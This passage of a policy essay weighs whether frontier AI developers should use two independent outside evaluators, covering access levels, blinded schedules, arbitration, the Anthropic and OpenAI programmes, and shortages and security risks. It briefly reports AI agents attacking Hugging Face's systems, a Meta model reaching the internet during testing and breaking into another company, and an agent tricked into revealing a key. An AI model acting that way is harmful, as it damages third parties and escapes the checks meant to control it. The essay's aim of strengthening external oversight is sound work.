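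| AL3 (white-box) | examine all the internals and train the model further | comprehensive | a step change, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Suppose a model answers a dangerous biology question correctly 2% of the time. An evaluator that collects 100 answers has a 13% chance of never seeing a correct one. If the answer is short, the evaluator can instead calculate the 2% directly from log-probabilities.

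Fine-tuning (training the model further) can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. Even at AL1, the developer can switch off the model's filters and supply a version that doesn't refuse requests. Since a release decision may depend on what the two evaluators find, the suggested uses point to AL3 for at least the most capable models.

Charnock and colleagues think the three levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which run from best practice to more innovative methods. Deeper access is also riskier. For example, an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, or carry knowledge from one developer to another.

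Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should start with AAL-1 and the leading ones should soon aim for AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

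This scale supports an argument for one deeper evaluation over two shallower ones. If two evaluators at AAL-1 both accept the developer's word that its filters are off, a filter left on by mistake will mislead both. A single evaluator at AAL-2 might inspect the system and find the filter.

Both evaluators need equal help with elicitation, or a difference in their scores may only reflect which one the developer helped more. For the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. A second evaluator of that model would have needed the same help. Each evaluator should also test with its own harness, so that they don't both miss whatever the developer's setup misses.

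### Working apart, then meeting

The evaluators work separately at first so that neither copies the other's answer or stops early because the other found nothing. The evidence for this comes from breast screening and from specialists examining skin biopsies, not from AI evaluators.

If the developer allows 20 business days, the schedule could look like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer gives both evaluators the same version of the model, the same technical documents and the same advice on prompts and settings. |
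| 2–13 | The evaluators test separately. |
| 14 | Each sends its findings, transcripts and a working copy of its harness to the regulator. |
| 15–18 | They meet, compare results task by task and try to disprove each other's negative findings. |
| 19–20 | Each signs its own report, with its original findings attached unchanged. |

The evaluators have to build and test their harnesses on an earlier model before day 1, or setup will take most of the testing time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one person to handle communication. That person could send any technical fix to both evaluators and record what help each received.

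Full access conflicts with blinding in one respect, because it includes the developer's own test results. The developer can withhold these until day 14 and then share them, since they may point to a capability that neither evaluator found.

Two teams are harder to keep separate when both work in the developer's building. They may eat lunch together or ask the same engineer what the other team is doing. They would need separate rooms and message channels, and the developer's staff would need instructions not to tell either team about the other's work.

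### Signing, arbitration and publication

If the two evaluators sign separate reports, a regulator can hold each one responsible for what it missed. In the free-riding model, this made both work harder. That model is an invented example, and the only other evidence is by analogy, from experiments on people doing other kinds of work. Separate reports also stop the evaluators from hiding a disagreement behind a vague compromise.

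If the two evaluators can't settle a dispute, someone outside the developer has to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a process in which the nonprofit takes disagreements over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may work for practical complaints, but a company's own committee is a poor judge of whether its model has a dangerous capability.

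The regulator should therefore appoint the panel that rules on disputed successes. At least one member should know the more unusual evaluator's methods well, so that the panel doesn't reject a result merely because it looks unfamiliar. The evidence for this risk again comes by analogy from arbitration in breast screening.

The regulator could publish both reports on the same day so that the developer can't release the milder one first. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time to fix findings before publication. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but the delay needs a limit so that a slow repair can't keep a report secret. The regulator should also receive the full text, since redactions can remove the evidence needed to judge a finding.

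### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge that month, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic has since started working with several evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic added METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and mentioned early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

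OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Three of the companies' agreements show how much the terms differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | six people | six people for four months | six weeks from early December |
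| Access | close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | limited to agreed subjects | a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | no veto, but redactions in narrow categories | redactions of confidential information | redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Apollo can likewise explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

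Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

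OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it can report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge.

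These programmes also provide little of the protection a second evaluator is meant to give. OpenAI's four assessors have separate tasks. Apollo examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR studies misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce examines OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses the models' internals. Their subjects overlap, so one could notice another's mistake, but no agreement requires two of them to test the same capability and compare results. OpenAI says outside testing of GPT-5 covered separate areas such as hacking, laboratory planning and long tasks.

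Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that outside evaluators produce useful results. Two teams with company laptops and full access could still run the same weak test, or find something important and be unable to publish the proof. Access produces evidence only when an evaluator uses it to run a test whose result depends on whether the capability is present, and reports enough for others to check.

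### The case against requiring two

The most practical objection is that there may not be enough qualified evaluators. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have six people each. Two teams of that size at each of five developers would need 60 people who can test the most advanced models. METR's list of posts includes only two summaries of pre-release evaluations from January to early November 2026, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, though METR also published several reviews and tested other models.

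If a law created more demand than good evaluators could meet, developers would hire weak ones. A weak enough second evaluator adds less than a bigger budget for the first would. The requirement could also draw experienced staff away from the first evaluator, which would weaken both.

Money is becoming less of a constraint. In late 2025, METR (2025) said that its three main areas of work could each use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly five times that total. If Anthropic and Accenture each spend $1 billion evenly over five years, they will spend $400 million a year together, though half will come from Anthropic, a company under evaluation. Training evaluators takes longer than raising money, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the field has to grow quickly without lowering its quality.

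Two evaluators who work in parallel need no more calendar time than one, so time is a weaker objection to using them. They do need more of the developer's staff time, and a team that gets less than a week can't do much, even if a second team is working at the same time. The remedy is to give evaluators access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some of the most serious risks, which can arise while the company is still developing the model or using it internally. Evaluators who start during training could also have their harnesses ready when the final version arrives.

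#### More people with sensitive access

A second evaluator gives thieves another place to look for passwords and secret data. METR had two security incidents in 2026 and described them in detail (METR, 2026).

In the first incident, a researcher put an AI-written app on a personal server that also held a key to METR's account for public models. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. In March, an attacker got the key by asking an AI agent on the server to reveal it, then spent three weeks using about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and because the key had no spending limit.

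In May, attackers made heavy use of AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. Some of the data came from sensitive models and should not have been in that database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

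METR concluded that neither incident exposed sensitive information to the attackers, but it treated both as near misses. It hired a security lead, moved its public services to an isolated system, and added monitoring and spending alerts. The incidents show that even an evaluator with information barriers and a security certification can make ordinary mistakes. A new firm that entered the market because of a two-evaluator rule would probably make more.

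Each additional testing firm also adds another test setup that could be misconfigured. Willison (2026) reports that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, let a Meta model reach the internet during an evaluation, and the model broke into another company's systems.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI already provide devices and workspace for their embedded evaluators. Using these keeps secrets in fewer places than sending copies to two outside offices, but it makes both evaluators depend on the developer's systems and makes blinding harder.

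#### What supporters of more evaluators want

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask every frontier developer to take in several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let evaluators explain publicly how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. Evaluators would have as much access as highly privileged employees, and no payment could depend on their findings.

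The forum and many of the signatories work in evaluation and could gain from more of it. Their argument for different viewpoints is still sound, and the right to report disagreements would fill a gap. But a developer could satisfy the letter's request for several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas" by giving each one a different area.

Supporters have a good answer to the shortage of expertise, which is that several organisations can share the second evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, so a biology group could supply the tasks while a technical team built the software to run them. The regulator would then have to check the subcontractors as well as the evaluators named on the reports, since the same biology group might be working for both.
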